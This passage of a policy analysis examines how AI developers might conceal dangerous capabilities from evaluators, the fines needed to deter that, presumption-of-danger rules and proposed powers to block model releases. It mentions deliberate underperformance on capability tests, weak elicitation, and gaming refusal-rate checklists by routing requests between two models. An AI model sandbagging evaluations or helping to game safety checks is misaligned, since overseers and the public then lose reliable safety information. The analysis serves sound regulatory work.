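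A dispute at OpenAI may have had such an effect. On 9 October 2026 the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

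The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to control what information employees share outside it, since a leaked training method could be very valuable to a rival. It could also use the same policy to punish someone for telling an evaluator something embarrassing. Employees who hear about the case can't easily tell which happened, so they may say less to evaluators either way.

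California's whistleblower protections may not help with this problem. They cover reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior, and METR is none of these. A law meant to let employees speak freely to embedded evaluators would have to add the evaluators to that list.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, signed the following month, also limits what employees can contribute. Apollo can't publish what staff say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the company from an employee's mistake or a misunderstood remark. But testers may mention a doubt only in conversation, and then OpenAI decides whether the public hears of it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

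### When a fine of $1 million is too small

In the worked example, concealment saves the developer 75 and costs it 20 in lost reputation, so the expected penalty must exceed 55 to change its mind. If each unit is $1 million, the fine it takes depends on the chance of detection:

| Chance of detection | Fine at which concealment stops paying |
|---|---|
| 20% | $275 million |
| 50% | $110 million |
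| 100% | $55 million |

California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below all of these. With a 20% chance of detection, the Attorney General would need to prove 275 violations. A single maximum fine would deter only a developer that expected to gain less than $200,000 from concealment, after subtracting the damage to its reputation.

Few launches of a leading model involve so little money. If a model would bring in $1 billion a year, delaying it by a week postpones about $19 million in sales. The developer may recover some of them later, but if it lost all those sales, then at the same chance of detection a fine would have to be about $96 million to offset the gain from avoiding the delay. A $1 million fine may be enough to make a company file its paperwork on time but too small to stop it from hiding a dangerous capability to avoid a delay.

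Fines can instead scale with a company's turnover. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine is $60 million, slightly more than the $55 million needed here. This assumes the regulator imposes the maximum, which regulators seldom do.

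If fines punish only false statements, larger fines could also encourage developers to avoid testing, because a developer that never ran a test has no result to misreport. Part of the penalty should therefore apply to developers that skip a required test or run it with less than the required effort. A regulator could check this from records of the prompts, tools and number of attempts.

The law could also make executives personally responsible for safety reports. Since 2002, chief executives of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. A similar rule for AI developers would be harder to dismiss as a cost of doing business. But it might also make executives prefer not to hear about testers' doubts, unless the testers had to sign the reports too.

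### Treating a model as dangerous until shown otherwise

A regulator could also reverse the burden of proof. Under a presumption of danger, a developer would have to adopt the safeguards for a threshold unless it showed that its model was below that threshold. Anthropic did something like this voluntarily when it introduced its stricter biology safeguards without proof that any model needed them.

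Under the presumption, an untested model needs the same safeguards as a dangerous one, so a developer saves nothing by not testing. Without it, a developer that only suspected its model had crossed a threshold saved 30 by leaving it untested. The presumption gives the developer a reason to test in the hope of a low score. But it also gives the developer more reason to test badly, because a low score now earns an exemption and weak elicitation is the easiest way to score low. The regulator would therefore have to use outside testers or demand good evidence that the developer tried hard to elicit the model's capabilities.

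Some harmless models would carry safeguards they don't need. Suppose that eight of ten new models are harmless and that good tests can clear five of the eight. If safeguards and delay cost 30 per model, the developers of the other three harmless models spend 90 in total for no benefit. That expense may be reasonable for protection against a pathogen. The cost is much higher where crossing the threshold means halting development and nobody knows how to show that a model is below it.

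*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out when a regulator can shift the burden to companies without driving away those that comply. In the model, a company pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence that limits its earnings according to its product's test results. The regulator sees only the product's behaviour on a limited sample, so the test sometimes fails a good product or passes a bad one.

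Suppose the fee is 10 and a company can earn 20 if its product passes. A compliant product passes 80% of the time, so its maker expects to earn 16 and enters. A non-compliant one passes 40% of the time, so its maker expects to earn 8 and stays out. The fee therefore deters makers of non-compliant products without the regulator having to identify them.

Singh and colleagues proved that a scheme can sort all companies correctly only if every random mixture of non-compliant products also counts as non-compliant. Formally, such a scheme exists if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions of test evidence is closed and convex. Checklists of separate requirements often break this condition.

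For example, a rule might require a service to refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests in each of two fields, biology and hacking. One model refuses 85% in biology and 100% in hacking, and another does the reverse, so each fails on its own. If the company sends each request to one of the two at random, the service refuses 92.5% in both fields and passes, although neither model has improved. An attacker could repeat a biology request until it reached the model that refuses only 85% of them.

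The regulator could prevent this by requiring the two refusal rates to average more than 95%. If every model in a mixture fails this test, the mixture fails too, and any service that passes must refuse more than 90% of requests in each field. But the stricter rule also excludes an honest company whose single model refuses 92.5% in both, so the regulator has to accept either the loophole or this unfair exclusion.

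The result is more useful for safeguards than for hidden capabilities. Singh and colleagues tried their method on fairness and on models' reliance on misleading patterns in data, two areas where a company wants its product to do well. But a developer that wants to look harmless gains by doing badly on a capability test, and a licence that rewarded low scores would encourage it to do so. The simplest version of the model also assumes that companies know whether they comply, but AI developers often don't know.

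### Powers to block a release

Several proposals before Congress would let the federal government block the release of an AI model. One of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues examined would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which comes close to presuming that the model is dangerous.

Senate leaders have discussed a different approach. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a September Reuters report on talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing them. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on who would run the tests, but Klobuchar insisted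 that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

Anthropic circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

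The proposals differ most when test results are ambiguous. A strict approval system would hold back a model that nobody can show to be safe or dangerous, while Anthropic's draft would let it go ahead. Anthropic's draft also gives a developer more reason to avoid creating evidence, because the government would have to prove its case largely from the developer's own tests and records. Without a licensing requirement, a developer could choose a lenient evaluator unless the bill controlled the choice in some other way.

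Stronger powers to block models also increase K, the immediate cost of an honest report. Suppose an honest report would cost the developer 200 instead of 30 if it led to a blocked launch, and the developer thinks one honest report in ten would do so. K rises to 47, and with a penalty of 100, the chance of detection needed to deter concealment rises from 55% to 72%. If the developer were sure its model would be blocked, a penalty of 100 would not deter concealment even if detection were certain.

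A harsh consequence can still do good if the developer doesn't control the measurement. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory for breaking the rules, and auditors hired by the factories often reported false readings. When the auditors became more truthful, the dirtiest factories cut their pollution the most. A developer facing an outside tester who could stop its launch would have less to gain from misreporting its own results and more to gain from restricting what the tester could see. The law would therefore need to specify the tester's access in advance, including a version of the model without its safeguards, enough time and computing power to elicit the model's best performance, and the right to test models used only inside the company.
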